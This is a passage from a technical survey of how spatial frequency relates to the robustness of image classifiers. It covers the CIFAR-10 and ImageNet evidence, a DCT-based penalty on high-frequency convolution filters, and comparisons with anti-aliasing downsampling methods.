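Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, arranged an image's Fourier coefficients in a grid with the lowest frequency at the centre. The coefficients within a radius r of the centre give a low-frequency image, and the rest give a high-frequency one. They show eight CIFAR-10 pictures, split at r = 12, for which a ResNet-18 classified the original and high-frequency images correctly but the low-frequency image incorrectly. To a person, the low-frequency images look almost identical to the originals, and the high-frequency ones show barely anything. The researchers selected these pictures, so the examples show that a network can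 use high-frequency detail but not how often it does.

Wang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness can conflict. If removing fine detail changes the network's answer but not a person's, the network cannot both classify the original correctly and withstand every perturbation of the size needed to remove that detail. But removing detail usually changes some pixels by much more than 1/255, so the argument has little bearing on the very small budgets at which clean-trained networks already fail.

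They also tracked the order of learning. After one pass through the training set, the network classified about 40% of the training images correctly from their low-frequency versions at r = 4. When they shuffled the labels, so that the network could only memorise, it learned almost nothing from those versions. They suggest that networks learn coarse patterns first because these generalise better, and add fine detail later to raise training accuracy.

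Networks trained only on the low-frequency part of images reached 61.7% accuracy on ordinary test images at r = 4 and 77.1% at r = 16. Networks trained only on the high-frequency part reached 20.0% at r = 4 and between 9% and 13%, close to chance, at larger radii. But these networks had never seen an ordinary image during training, so their low scores may reflect the unfamiliar test images as well as a lack of information in the fine detail.

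In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by filtering the training and test images the same way. On ImageNet, networks scored above 50% using detail that people can hardly see, and above 30% on pictures reduced to blobs of colour. Fine detail is therefore an example of the predictive but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

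When theorists say that networks learn low frequencies first, they often mean the frequency of the learned function, which is how quickly the output changes as the input changes. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) distinguishes this from the frequencies in an image. A theorem about the learned function does not establish that a network learns an image's coarse content first.

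### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

Yin and colleagues measured which frequencies each corruption affects by subtracting the original image from its corrupted version and analyzing the difference. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it contains far more high-frequency energy than a photograph does. Many kinds of blur remove or change high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect low ones. A network that does not use fine detail should therefore be more robust to noise and blur, and less robust to fog and contrast changes.

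They tested this on CIFAR-10-C with several versions of a wide residual network. One was trained normally on clean images, another on images with added Gaussian noise, and a third adversarially. A fourth had a low-pass filter in front of it to remove high frequencies from every image. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the corruption results averaged over the five severities.

| Test images | Clean training | Noise in training | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter |
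|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96 | 94 | 87 | 92 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 88 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 74 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 82 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 69 |

The low-pass network is the most informative for native robustness because it was trained without attacked or noisy images. It averaged 83% accuracy over all 15 corruptions, compared with 77% for the ordinary network, even though it lost 8 percentage points on fog and 13 on contrast. On ImageNet, the low-pass filter lowered accuracy on fog from 57% to 40% and raised the average over 12 corruptions by only 1.5 points. A mild high-pass filter raised accuracy on fog to 65%. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) likewise describes robustness to low-frequency corruptions as harder to achieve.

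Yin and colleagues also added one wave at a time to the test images, always with the same L2 norm, and recorded the error for each frequency. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on clean images was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, so its weakness extends well beyond the finest detail. Training on noisy or adversarial images greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the very lowest.

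Training on noise with the same spectrum as fog reduced accuracy under the most severe fog from 74% to 46%, so frequency alone does not explain robustness to fog. Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs contain much of their information at low frequencies. Varied training images can still help across the spectrum. In *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022), adding wave patterns to an existing mix of augmentations made a CIFAR-10 network much less sensitive at all frequencies, although robustness gained this way is not native.

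### Texture is not the same as high frequency

The preference for texture that Geirhos and colleagues found in ImageNet networks is different from a reliance on fine detail, although fine texture consists largely of high frequencies. An object's outline is a set of edges, and sharp edges also contain high frequencies, so a network could classify by shape and still need fine detail.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, measured low-frequency accuracy and shape bias in 48 networks. All were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet by different methods, so differences in architecture could not affect the comparison. To get a low-frequency score, they divided each network's accuracy on images that keep only the lowest 10, 20, 30 or 40% of frequencies by its clean accuracy, then averaged over the four cut-offs. This score had a rank correlation of 0.66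 with shape bias, but some networks did not fit the pattern. The ordinary ResNet-50 had a low-frequency score of 0.63 but a shape bias of only 0.21. A network trained on the stylised images of Geirhos and colleagues had a shape bias of 0.81 but a low-frequency score of only 0.56.

A higher shape bias doesn't reliably make networks more robust either. Geirhos and colleagues argued that it does, but Gavrikov and Keuper cite an augmentation that raised shape bias without making networks more robust to corruptions. In their own sample, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell steadily as shape bias rose. The adversarially trained networks did best under attack with a shape bias of about 0.5, well below the human score.

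*On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (Carletti, Terzi and Susto, 2022) reports that adversarially trained networks also rely more on colour. An image's average colour is its lowest-frequency component. This preference for simple, coarse features creates a different weakness, since the paper also reports that putting a plain coloured frame around a picture, which would not mislead a person, can significantly reduce these networks' accuracy.

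### The frequencies in learned filters

Lukasik and colleagues looked for frequency preferences in the networks' weights. They rewrote each convolution filter as a combination of DCT patterns and averaged the sizes of the coefficients over each layer.

They first analysed two networks trained on ImageNet without any robustness method, EfficientNet-B0 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. The early layers used all frequencies fairly evenly or relied more on high ones. Deeper layers clearly relied more on low frequencies, and some seemed to discard most high-frequency information.

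They then trained EfficientNet-B0 on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs, once normally and once adversarially. Adversarial training moved the first layers towards low frequencies early in training but made no obvious difference in the deeper layers. This led them to propose penalizing high-frequency weights in the early layers.

A filter's frequencies correspond directly to image frequencies only in the first layer, where convolution multiplies the image's spectrum by the filter's. Later filters work on feature maps that have already passed through non-linear functions and often downsampling, so a low-frequency filter deep in the network may still respond to fine detail in the image. The averages also don't measure how much later layers use each filter's output.

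Wang and colleagues reported that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had smoother first-layer filters than an ordinary one, but Lukasik and colleagues object that modern networks trained against L∞ attacks mostly learn thresholding filters in that layer, which are hardly smooth. Their own evidence for a shift toward smoother filters comes from several early layers and from tracking the network through training.

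### Attacks depend on the dataset

Maiya and colleagues argue that the view of adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise came largely from experiments on CIFAR-10. They computed how strongly each DCT frequency in a perturbation affected a network's output. For clean-trained networks on CIFAR-10, high frequencies had the strongest effects, and adversarial training shifted these effects towards low frequencies. On ImageNet and its smaller derivative TinyImageNet, the effects were concentrated at low to middle frequencies even before adversarial training. The results were similar for another architecture and for L2 attacks. They were also similar for resized images, so image size alone does not explain the difference between datasets.

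They also restricted attacks to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked better against clean-trained networks and low-frequency attacks worked better against adversarially trained ones. On the other two datasets, the pattern was much the same for both kinds of network, and adversarial training improved robustness across the spectrum. The L∞ attacks were not strictly confined to the chosen frequency, because their sign operation spreads some of the perturbation into others. The L2 attacks do not have this problem.

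A training experiment suggests why the datasets differ. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images after randomly removing 90% of the components in the lowest quarter of the frequency range, then tested the networks on ordinary images. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. The ImageNet network depends much more on coarse content, so an attacker has more to gain by changing that content.

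The frequencies an attack uses depend on the network as well as the data. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that when a model relies more on low frequencies, the perturbations against it are concentrated there too. Removing fine detail therefore cannot stop an attacker who adapts to the network. Yin and colleagues make the same point about JPEG compression as a defence. A native method based on frequency must leave the network hard to fool at the frequencies it still uses.

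### Comparing many networks

Across all 48 of Gavrikov and Keuper's networks, those with a stronger low-frequency bias tended to be more accurate under PGD attack, but not on ordinary images, corrupted images, or pictures such as sketches and cartoons. Networks that could recognise some images from high frequencies alone tended to do better on all three kinds of image and worse under attack. Even the best of them recognised only 9% of high-frequency images on average, so a little sensitivity to fine detail may be useful without being the main basis for classification.

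The networks with the highest robust accuracy were all adversarially trained with nearly the same settings, so the correlation with PGD robustness could reflect some other effect of adversarial training. Among the remaining networks, low-frequency bias correlated moderately with both adversarial and corruption robustness, but the results varied widely. Those networks are more relevant to native robustness, although many used augmentation that goes well beyond clean training. Gavrikov and Keuper say their data neither prove nor rule out a causal link.

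Human vision does not simply favour the lowest frequencies either. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) tested how well 14 people and 76 networks classified grey, low-contrast ImageNet pictures with noise in one frequency band at a time. For each band, they measured the noise level that reduced accuracy to 50%. People were sensitive to noise in a band about one octave wide (an octave is a doubling of frequency). The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide. Stronger adversarial training widened the networks' bands further and made the networks more robust to PGD attacks.

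This result seems to conflict with the finding that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to high-frequency noise. The low contrast of the images may partly explain the conflict, because adversarially trained networks handle low contrast poorly. A network that starts closer to the 50% accuracy threshold needs less noise to reach it in every band, so its measured band can look wider. Gavrikov and Keuper corrected for accuracy on the low-contrast images without noise. They found no correlation between the band's centre frequency and any of their robustness measures, even among adversarially trained networks. A general shift from high to low frequencies should have moved that centre.

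### Does relying on low frequencies cause robustness?

Experiments that change a network's use of frequencies provide better evidence of cause than correlations do. Wang and colleagues smoothed the first-layer filters of a trained ResNet-18 by adding to each weight its eight neighbours multiplied by ρ, without retraining. With ρ = 1, accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.03, roughly 8/255, rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. An adversarially trained network reached 40.3% under the same attack and 70.7% on clean images. Smoothing gave about a fifth of the gain from adversarial training and reduced clean accuracy more, though retraining might have recovered some of that loss.

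In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024) replaced the first layers of several networks with a fixed DCT of each 8×8 block of pixels and trained the networks on clean images. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.003, slightly below 1/255, from 57.6% to 67.2%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The transform keeps all the information in each block, including fine detail, so the gain must come from how the later layers learn to use the coefficients. Liao and colleagues attribute it mainly to better use of low frequencies. But the new front end also removes several trainable layers and shrinks the image eightfold in each direction, and either change could affect robustness.

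In another experiment, Maiya and colleagues varied the frequencies of the perturbations used in adversarial training. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, giving more weight to low frequencies generally made networks more robust but less accurate on clean images, although robustness on ImageNet dropped sharply at the most extreme setting. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply, because training gave too little weight to the high frequencies that matter for attacks on that dataset. Networks became robust by learning to withstand changes at the frequencies attackers could exploit, which were often low.

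Reducing a network's reliance on fine detail can therefore make it somewhat more robust, most clearly to noise and blur and, on CIFAR-10, to small attacks. It does not explain most of the robustness that adversarial training provides, and it makes networks worse on fog and low contrast. Adversarially trained networks probably rely more on low frequencies largely because they have learned to resist attacks, especially on CIFAR-10, where those attacks rely heavily on high frequencies.

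## Can penalising high-frequency filters make a network more robust?

Lukasik and colleagues trained networks to prefer low frequencies by penalising early-layer filters that respond to fine detail, while keeping the ordinary images and labels. On CIFAR-10, this makes networks clearly harder to fool with changes of one brightness step. The gains are much smaller on some other datasets, and on ImageNet the method gives almost no protection against strong attacks.

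### Writing a filter as a sum of patterns

The discrete cosine transform can split a filter into waves just as it splits a row of pixels. A k×k filter needs k² basis patterns. The pattern with vertical frequency i and horizontal frequency j has the entries

$$V_{i,j,m,n} = \cos\!\Big[\frac{\pi i}{k}\Big(m+\tfrac12\Big)\Big]\cos\!\Big[\frac{\pi j}{k}\Big(n+\tfrac12\Big)\Big],$$

where m and n number the rows and columns from 0. Lukasik and colleagues divide each pattern by the sum of its absolute values. Every filter W is then a weighted sum of the patterns, W = Σ C_{i,j}V_{i,j}, and the network learns the coefficients C.

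For a 3×3 filter, each pattern is the product of a column and a row, each taken from one of three sequences: a constant one (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), a slowly changing one (1/2, 0, −1/2) and a fast-changing one (1/4, −1/2, 1/4). The constant pattern V₀,₀ therefore has nine entries of 1/9. V₂,₂ has 1/4 in the centre, −1/8 at the sides and 1/16 in the corners.

Take a filter that simply copies the pixel beneath it, with a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere. In this basis it is

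$$W = V_{0,0} - \tfrac43 V_{0,2} - \tfrac43 V_{2,0} + \tfrac{16}{9} V_{2,2}.$$

The four terms add up to 1/9 + 2/9 + 2/9 + 4/9 = 1 at the centre and cancel everywhere else. Halving the three high-frequency coefficients gives a mild blur, with 5/9 at the centre and 1/18 in each of the other eight positions. Removing them leaves only V₀,₀, which averages all nine pixels.

On a uniform patch of brightness 1, all three filters output 1. On a checkerboard of +1 and −1, centred on a +1, the copying filter outputs 1, the mild blur 5/9 and the average 1/9. Smoothing therefore weakens a fine perturbation but not a coarse one. An attacker who brightens all nine pixels by one step still raises the output of all three filters by a full step. The method can help only if coarse changes of that size do less harm than fine ones in the later layers, which is plausible for photographs because most of their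 contrast is coarse.

### The penalty

Lukasik and colleagues penalise the highest frequencies and also require the constant term to outweigh its neighbours. For one layer, the penalty is

$$R(C) = a\,\|C_{\text{high}}\|_2 + \rho\,\max\big(\|C_{\text{near}}\|_2 - \|C_{0,0}\|_2,\; 0\big).$$

For 3×3 filters, C_high contains the five coefficients with a 2 in either index, and C_near contains C₀,₁, C₁,₀ and C₁,₁. For larger filters, the high frequencies start at index k/2, rounded up. Each norm covers all the filters in the layer. ρ is 1 by default, and setting it to 0 removes the second term.

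The published equation multiplies the first term by a frequency index, which is 2 for a 3×3 filter, but the accompanying text gives the multiplier as k/2, or 1.5. Taken literally, the equation also counts the constant term among its own neighbours, so the difference in the second term could never be negative. Because these details are unclear, the version above follows the stated aim of the penalty and the descriptions of the ablation experiments.

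If the copying filter were the only one in its layer, its three high coefficients would have a norm of 2.59, and with a = 2 its penalty would be 5.18. The mild blur would receive half that penalty and the average none. A pure edge filter, V₀,₁, has no high coefficients, but the second term would penalise it by 1 because its constant term is zero. In a real layer it may receive no penalty, since other filters can supply enough constant weight to satisfy the condition for the whole layer.

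The full training objective is

$$\min_\theta\; L(f(x;\theta),y) + \lambda \sum_{C \in \text{coefs}(\theta,h)} R(C),$$

where coefs(θ, h) is the set of coefficients in the first 1/h of the network's layers. The default, h = 3, covers the first seven of ResNet-20's 19 convolution layers. A high-frequency coefficient survives if it lowers the classification loss by more than it costs. A fixed low-pass filter, by contrast, deletes the same detail whether or not the classifier needs it.

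Because the first term is a norm rather than a squared norm, its gradient with respect to the high-frequency coefficients as a group stays the same size even when they are already small. This may be why the strength λ has so little effect. As λ rose from 0.01 to 0.1, ResNet-20's accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 25.9% and 26.8%.

A network could also lower the penalty by shrinking all of a filter's coefficients together, which barely changes what the next layer receives if a normalisation step follows the convolution. The feature maps suggest that the penalty did more than shrink filters. In the penalised layers of ResNet-20, the maps moved clearly towards low frequencies, although less than under adversarial training. The maps in deeper layers moved slightly towards high frequencies.

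Lukasik and colleagues base their theoretical argument for the second term on shapes. Along a line through a picture, an object's silhouette is roughly a rectangular pulse, 0 outside the object and 1 inside. They derive the cosine transform of such a pulse and find that its amplitude at frequency k is roughly proportional to 1/k. They argue that the coefficients of filters that respond to shape should therefore also shrink as frequency rises. But the derivation concerns a pulse in an image, and a 3×3 filter covers only three pixels in each direction. Its "low" frequencies include most of the picture's structure, texture as well as shape, so the experiments are better evidence for the penalty than this argument.

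### Two ways to learn the coefficients

Weight decomposition first combines the coefficients and patterns into an ordinary filter and then applies it to the feature maps. Signal decomposition applies every fixed pattern to every input channel and then adds up the results with the learned coefficients as weights. Because convolution is linear, the outputs are the same:

$$\sum_{d,m,n} C_{s,d,m,n}\,(V_{m,n} * x_d) = \sum_{d,m,n} (C_{s,d,m,n}\,V_{m,n}) * x_d .$$

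Here m and n index the patterns, d the input channels and s the output channel.

Training can still end with different filters. Lukasik and colleagues point to differences in rounding and in the order of operations on the backward pass. Learning coefficients instead of weights also changes the step sizes. Under plain gradient descent, a step along each pattern is scaled by that pattern's squared length, which is 1/9 for V₀,₀ and 1/4 for V₁,₁. The constant part of a filter therefore changes more slowly than some of the other parts.

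Signal decomposition is much slower than weight decomposition. On an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, an ordinary ResNet-20 handled 128,000 images per second, the version with weight decomposition 124,300 and the one with signal decomposition 28,000. A training step on 512 images took 24.7, 24.9 and 51.9 milliseconds respectively. Signal decomposition also stores 19% more parameters, though the extra ones are fixed, and needs much more memory for its additional channels. Since the forward pass is mathematically the same, one could convert the coefficients back into ordinary filters after training to avoid the slowdown when the network is used.

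### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs, with AutoAttack at ε = 1/255. The penalised rows use signal decomposition.

| Network | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Ordinary | 91.29 | 10.78 | 67.96 |
| ResNet-20 | Decomposition only | 91.36 | 11.97 | 67.48 |
| ResNet-20 | With penalty | 90.54 | 29.14 | 74.14 |
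| ResNet-9 | Ordinary | 94.29 | 37.49 | 73.38 |
| ResNet-9 | Decomposition only | 93.97 | 36.00 | 73.48 |
| ResNet-9 | With penalty | 93.09 | 44.80 | 77.72 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Ordinary | 90.38 | 45.51 | 68.09 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Decomposition only | 90.44 | 43.39 | 66.65 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | With penalty | 89.18 | 53.50 | 71.87 |

With the penalty, ResNet-20 gains 18.4 percentage points of accuracy under AutoAttack and loses less than one on clean images. The standard deviations over the five runs are 0.3 points without the penalty and 1.2 with it, so chance differences between runs cannot explain the gain. Weight decomposition does nearly as well, with 26.79% accuracy under AutoAttack and 89.86% on clean images. The other two networks start out more robust and gain about seven or eight points.

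Architecture affects robustness more than the penalty does. An ordinary EfficientNet-B0 has far higher robust accuracy than a penalised ResNet-20, at almost the same clean accuracy.

The published figures are the best of several settings of λ and h, so they could overstate how well the method works. For ResNet-20 the choice of settings makes little difference, because even the worst combination reached 25.00% accuracy under AutoAttack.

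The penalty helps most against the strongest attack. For ResNet-20, accuracy rose by 2.6 points under FGSM, 13.5 under PGD and 18.4 under AutoAttack. If the penalty had only made the gradients misleading, we would expect larger gains against simple gradient attacks than against AutoAttack.

### Is frequency really the cause?

Any penalty on the weights might make a network smoother and therefore more robust. To test this, Lukasik and colleagues reversed the penalty to penalise low frequencies. Without any penalty, ResNet-20 with weight decomposition had 10.72% accuracy under AutoAttack. The reversed penalty lowered this to between 3.3% and 6.2%, depending on λ, and also lowered corruption accuracy. Clean accuracy stayed above 90%. The architecture, data and training procedure were the same, and only the penalised frequencies changed.

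Another version penalised only the filters' mixed frequencies, leaving the purely horizontal and purely vertical ones alone. With weight decomposition, it reached at most 24.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 26.8% for the standard penalty. Detail in a single direction therefore contributes to the network's vulnerability to attack, but most of the penalty's gain does not depend on suppressing it.

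The rule that the constant term must dominate adds little. With signal decomposition and λ = 0.01, removing it lowered robust accuracy from 29.1% to 27.4%, and with weight decomposition it made no difference. Under PGD, EfficientNet-B0 scored 50.0% with no penalty, 50.2% with a penalty that only ordered the frequencies by size, without pushing the highest ones towards zero, and 58.4% with the standard penalty.

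Most of the benefit comes from the first few layers. With weight decomposition and λ = 0.05, penalising only the first three convolution layers of ResNet-20 gave 22.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 26.8% for the first third of the network and 26.2% for all of it. Clean accuracy fell from 90.4% to 89.9% and then 88.8% as the penalty covered more layers.

Restricting the penalty to early layers also partly fits the evidence from adversarially trained networks. *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper) compared the 3×3 filters of 71 public robust models with those of ordinarily trained models of the same architectures. The first layer differed strongly, and in the robust models it contained filters that partly remove perturbations. But the deepest layers also differed strongly, with more diverse and less sparse filters in the robust models.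 A frequency penalty on early layers does not reproduce these differences in the deepest layers.

### Gains and losses on corruptions

The rise in ResNet-20's average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, from 67.96% to 74.14%, hides large differences between corruptions. At the highest severity, with signal decomposition, accuracy changed as follows:

| Corruption | Ordinary | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 38.11 | 80.04 |
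| Gaussian blur | 35.35 | 57.60 |
| Frost | 50.60 | 69.51 |
| Glass blur | 38.31 | 54.24 |
| Gaussian noise | 23.77 | 31.95 |
| Fog | 62.74 | 62.38 |
| Saturation | 82.37 | 79.91 |
| Contrast | 26.18 | 22.10 |
| Impulse noise | 32.01 | 25.09 |

Pixelation alone accounts for about a quarter of the total gain over all 19 corruptions at this severity. It destroys the fine detail that the penalty trains the network to do without. The frequency account predicts the accompanying losses on contrast and saturation. On EfficientNet-B0, fog accuracy also fell, from 54.8% to 50.2%.

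The results on impulse noise are harder to explain. Accuracy fell in all three networks with signal decomposition, and the largest drop was almost nine points, in EfficientNet-B0. Lukasik and colleagues list impulse noise with brightness and contrast among the low-frequency corruptions, but it consists of isolated wrong pixels, and a single isolated pixel has a flat spectrum. Averaging removes such pixels poorly because it spreads each one over its neighbours, which may be why accuracy fell on impulse noise while it rose on Gaussian noise.

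### Other datasets

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes but the same image size as CIFAR-10, ResNet-9's AutoAttack accuracy rose from 10.1% to 18.3% with signal decomposition and the penalty, while its clean accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 75.3%. ResNet-20's AutoAttack accuracy rose from 1.2% to just 5.6% with weight decomposition, so it remained almost defenceless, and its clean accuracy fell by nearly four points.

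The gains are small elsewhere. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, ResNet-20 rose from 69.8% to 73.3%. On TinyImageNet, ResNet-9 rose from 9.6% to 10.4% but lost two points of clean accuracy. Lukasik and colleagues note that attacks on these two datasets use low frequencies more than high ones, so a penalty on high frequencies does not target the frequencies the attacks mainly use.

Signal decomposition can account for much of the change by itself. On SVHN, it raised robust accuracy by 1.9 points alone and by 3.2 points with the penalty added. On MNIST, at the much larger budget of 16/255, the ordinary ResNet-20 scored 8.9%, signal decomposition alone 16.8%, and signal decomposition with the penalty 21.7%. Five runs are too few to establish how large each contribution is on MNIST, where the standard deviation between runs was 11.5 points for signal decomposition alone.

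For EfficientNet-B0 on CIFAR-100, weight decomposition alone cut robust accuracy from 18.8% to 9.9%, so the penalty had to make up that loss before it produced any net gain. The penalty does not need a decomposition, because the coefficients are a fixed linear function of ordinary filter weights and one can compute them at each step. Training a network that way would isolate the effect of the penalty, but every penalised network in the paper's results uses one of the two decompositions.

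### ImageNet

Lukasik and colleagues trained two networks on ImageNet, each once in the ordinary way and once with weight decomposition plus the penalty. The results below are in per cent, and PGD uses ε = 1/255. Higher is better except on ImageNet-C.

| Test | EfficientNet-B0, ordinary | EfficientNet-B0, penalty | ConvNeXt-Tiny, ordinary | ConvNeXt-Tiny, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 75.44 | 75.44 | 81.32 | 79.25 |
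| PGD | 2.32 | 4.43 | 3.93 | 4.22 |
| ImageNet-C error | 54.54 | 52.03 | 41.92 | 44.31 |
| Cue-conflict score | 23.52 | 29.38 | 24.84 | 32.27 |
| Silhouettes | 51.25 | 58.13 | 62.50 | 65.62 |
| Edge drawings | 35.00 | 36.25 | 48.12 | 38.75 |

Neither network withstands PGD to any useful degree, and both score 0% under AutoAttack. They therefore fail the paper's own first requirement for native robustness, resistance to very small attacks. The likely reason is that attacks on ImageNet rely on low to middle frequencies, as Maiya and colleagues found.

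Corruption error fell for EfficientNet-B0 but rose by 2.4 points for ConvNeXt-Tiny. The decomposition alone accounted for 1.1 of those points. A possible explanation given in the paper is that ConvNeXt's larger 7×7 filters need different settings. Each configuration was run only once, so it is also unclear how much of a two-point difference is due to chance.

Both networks relied more on shape in the cue-conflict test, although they remained far below the human score of about 96%. Better recognition of silhouettes also suggests a greater reliance on shape. But ConvNeXt-Tiny became nine points worse at recognising edge drawings, which contain an object's shape and little else. The penalty made this network favour broad, filled shapes over thin outlines, which is a narrower change than a general improvement in recognising shape. The network also became less robust to corruptions as its preference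 for shape grew.

### Comparison with smoother downsampling

Other researchers have tried to reduce the influence of high frequencies where the network shrinks its feature maps. Blur pooling, adaptive blur pooling and wavelet pooling smooth the maps in different ways, and FrequencyLowCut pooling removes high frequencies in the Fourier domain. Lukasik and colleagues trained all four on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20. Accuracy is again in per cent, both attacks use ε = 1/255, and speed is in thousands of images per second.

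| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10-C | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91.29 | 30.92 | 10.78 | 67.96 | 128.0 |
| FrequencyLowCut pooling | 91.52 | 30.25 | 8.48 | 68.75 | 82.7 |
| Blur pooling | 89.89 | 29.43 | 15.58 | 66.73 | 113.0 |
| Adaptive blur pooling | 89.48 | 32.09 | 18.22 | 67.17 | 34.4 |
| Wavelet pooling | 89.89 | 27.88 | 13.78 | 67.40 | 103.0 |
| Penalty, weight decomposition | 89.86 | 41.81 | 26.79 | 74.04 | 124.3 |
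| Penalty, signal decomposition | 90.54 | 44.42 | 29.14 | 74.14 | 28.0 |

Weight decomposition with the penalty is the most practical choice here. It is faster and more robust than all the pooling methods, and its clean accuracy is similar to that of the three smoothing methods. ResNet-20 shrinks its feature maps only twice, so a change to downsampling affects the network in few places, whereas the penalty applies to seven layers. The pooling methods might compare better on a network with more downsampling steps.

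The penalty's advantage may also come partly from tuning, since the results include several settings for the penalty but only one for each competitor. The result for another competitor, Patch Gaussian augmentation, raises the same doubt. This method adds noise to random patches of the training images, so it is not native. Training on noise usually improves accuracy on noisy images a great deal, but in this comparison Patch Gaussian left average corruption accuracy essentially unchanged, at 67.73%.

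Combining methods gives mixed results. When FrequencyLowCut pooling was added to signal decomposition with the penalty, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 44.8% to 46.1% for ResNet-9 but fell from 53.5% to 50.3% for EfficientNet-B0.

Lukasik and colleagues also tried the filter smoothing that Wang and colleagues had proposed to improve robustness, but could not reproduce its benefit. On ResNet-9, it reduced clean accuracy from 94.3% to 87.6%, AutoAttack accuracy from 37.5% to 29.2%, and corruption accuracy from 73.4% to 32.9%. The two groups used different networks and budgets, so their results do not directly contradict each other. But they suggest that blurring filters by a fixed rule is much less reliable than letting the network learn which detail to keep.

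### Other penalties on frequency

Constraining filters by frequency predates the DCT penalty. *Exploring Frequency Domain Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) controlled what share of the first layer's filters handled low, middle and high frequencies. Changing these shares had little effect on clean accuracy but a larger effect on robustness to corruptions. In *Robust Learning with Frequency Domain Regularization*, Guo and Ouyang (2020) also constrained the filters' spectra, but had the network learn which frequencies to keep. They argued that the useful frequencies need not form a single continuous band and may depend on the layer.

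Absum, another earlier weight penalty, works almost in the opposite direction. It penalises the absolute value of the sum of each filter's weights to make networks less sensitive to single-wave perturbations. In the basis used here, every pattern except V₀,₀ sums to zero, so the sum of a filter's weights equals C₀,₀. Absum therefore shrinks the constant term that the DCT penalty protects. The reversed penalty, which also targets that term, made ResNet-20 easier to fool. The reversed penalty differs from Absum, and resisting single waves is a different goal from resisting AutoAttack, but the result makes it unlikely that shrinking the constant term would improve native robustness in general.

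Several methods act on something other than the weights:

- *Frequency Dropout* (2022) applies randomly chosen filters to the feature maps during training. It improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at every severity but needed longer training.
- *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) penalises the network's sensitivity to chosen image frequencies. When the test removed much of the fine detail from ImageNet-sized pictures, accuracy fell by about 1% with the low-frequency version of the penalty and about 7% without it.
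- *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) pushes the first few layers to respond alike to an image and a blurred copy of it.

The last of these trains on blurred copies, so its robustness is less clearly native. Lukasik and colleagues give further reasons to penalise filter weights rather than feature maps. A penalty on filters is independent of the data, whereas one on feature maps depends on which frequencies the training images contain. The filter penalty also acts on each small patch rather than on the whole scene.

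*Frequency Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) attributes the low clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks to their heavy reliance on low frequencies. The DCT penalty also reduced clean accuracy in most of the experiments, though the effect was milder.

A direct successor, *First Line of Defense* (Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani, 2025), achieved more robustness than the DCT penalty but lower clean accuracy. It replaced only the first layer, using many large filters followed by max pooling, and trained on clean images. On CIFAR-10, its ResNet-20 reached 55.14% under AutoAttack at ε = 1/255, compared with 29.14% for the DCT penalty, but its clean accuracy was 83.09% instead of 90.54%. Both differences were smaller with EfficientNet-B0, which reached 62.27% against 53.50% under AutoAttack and 87.14% against 89.18% on clean images.

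Suresh and colleagues took the figures for the DCT penalty from the original paper instead of retraining the networks, so their comparison does not test whether the penalty's gains can be reproduced. They did evaluate their own ordinary ResNet-20, which scored 12.41% under AutoAttack, close to the 10.78% that Lukasik and colleagues had reported. This result independently supports the low baseline, but the evidence for the size of the improvement still comes from the original experiments.

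## Does better downsampling make a network more robust?

A penalty on high-frequency filters weakens fine detail, but when the network shrinks its feature maps, aliasing can still turn the remaining detail into false coarse patterns. Several methods reduce or prevent this aliasing. In cleanly trained networks, they make classifications more stable when an image shifts and often improve accuracy on corrupted images. Their effect on robustness to attacks is small and varies between networks.

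### How sampling creates false patterns

A row of pixels that alternates between 1 and −1 has the finest pattern a row can hold. Keeping every second value turns it into a constant row of 1s, or of −1s if the sampling starts one pixel later.

The sampling theorem gives the condition for avoiding this. Evenly spaced samples fully determine a signal if it contains only frequencies below half the sampling rate, a limit called the Nyquist frequency. With one sample per pixel, the limit is half a cycle per pixel. When a network drops every second value, the limit falls to a quarter of a cycle per pixel, and any wave with a higher frequency f reappears as a wave of frequency 1/2 − f. For example, a wave with three cycles in eight pixels and a wave with one cycle in eight pixels both leave the samples 1, 0, −1, 0.

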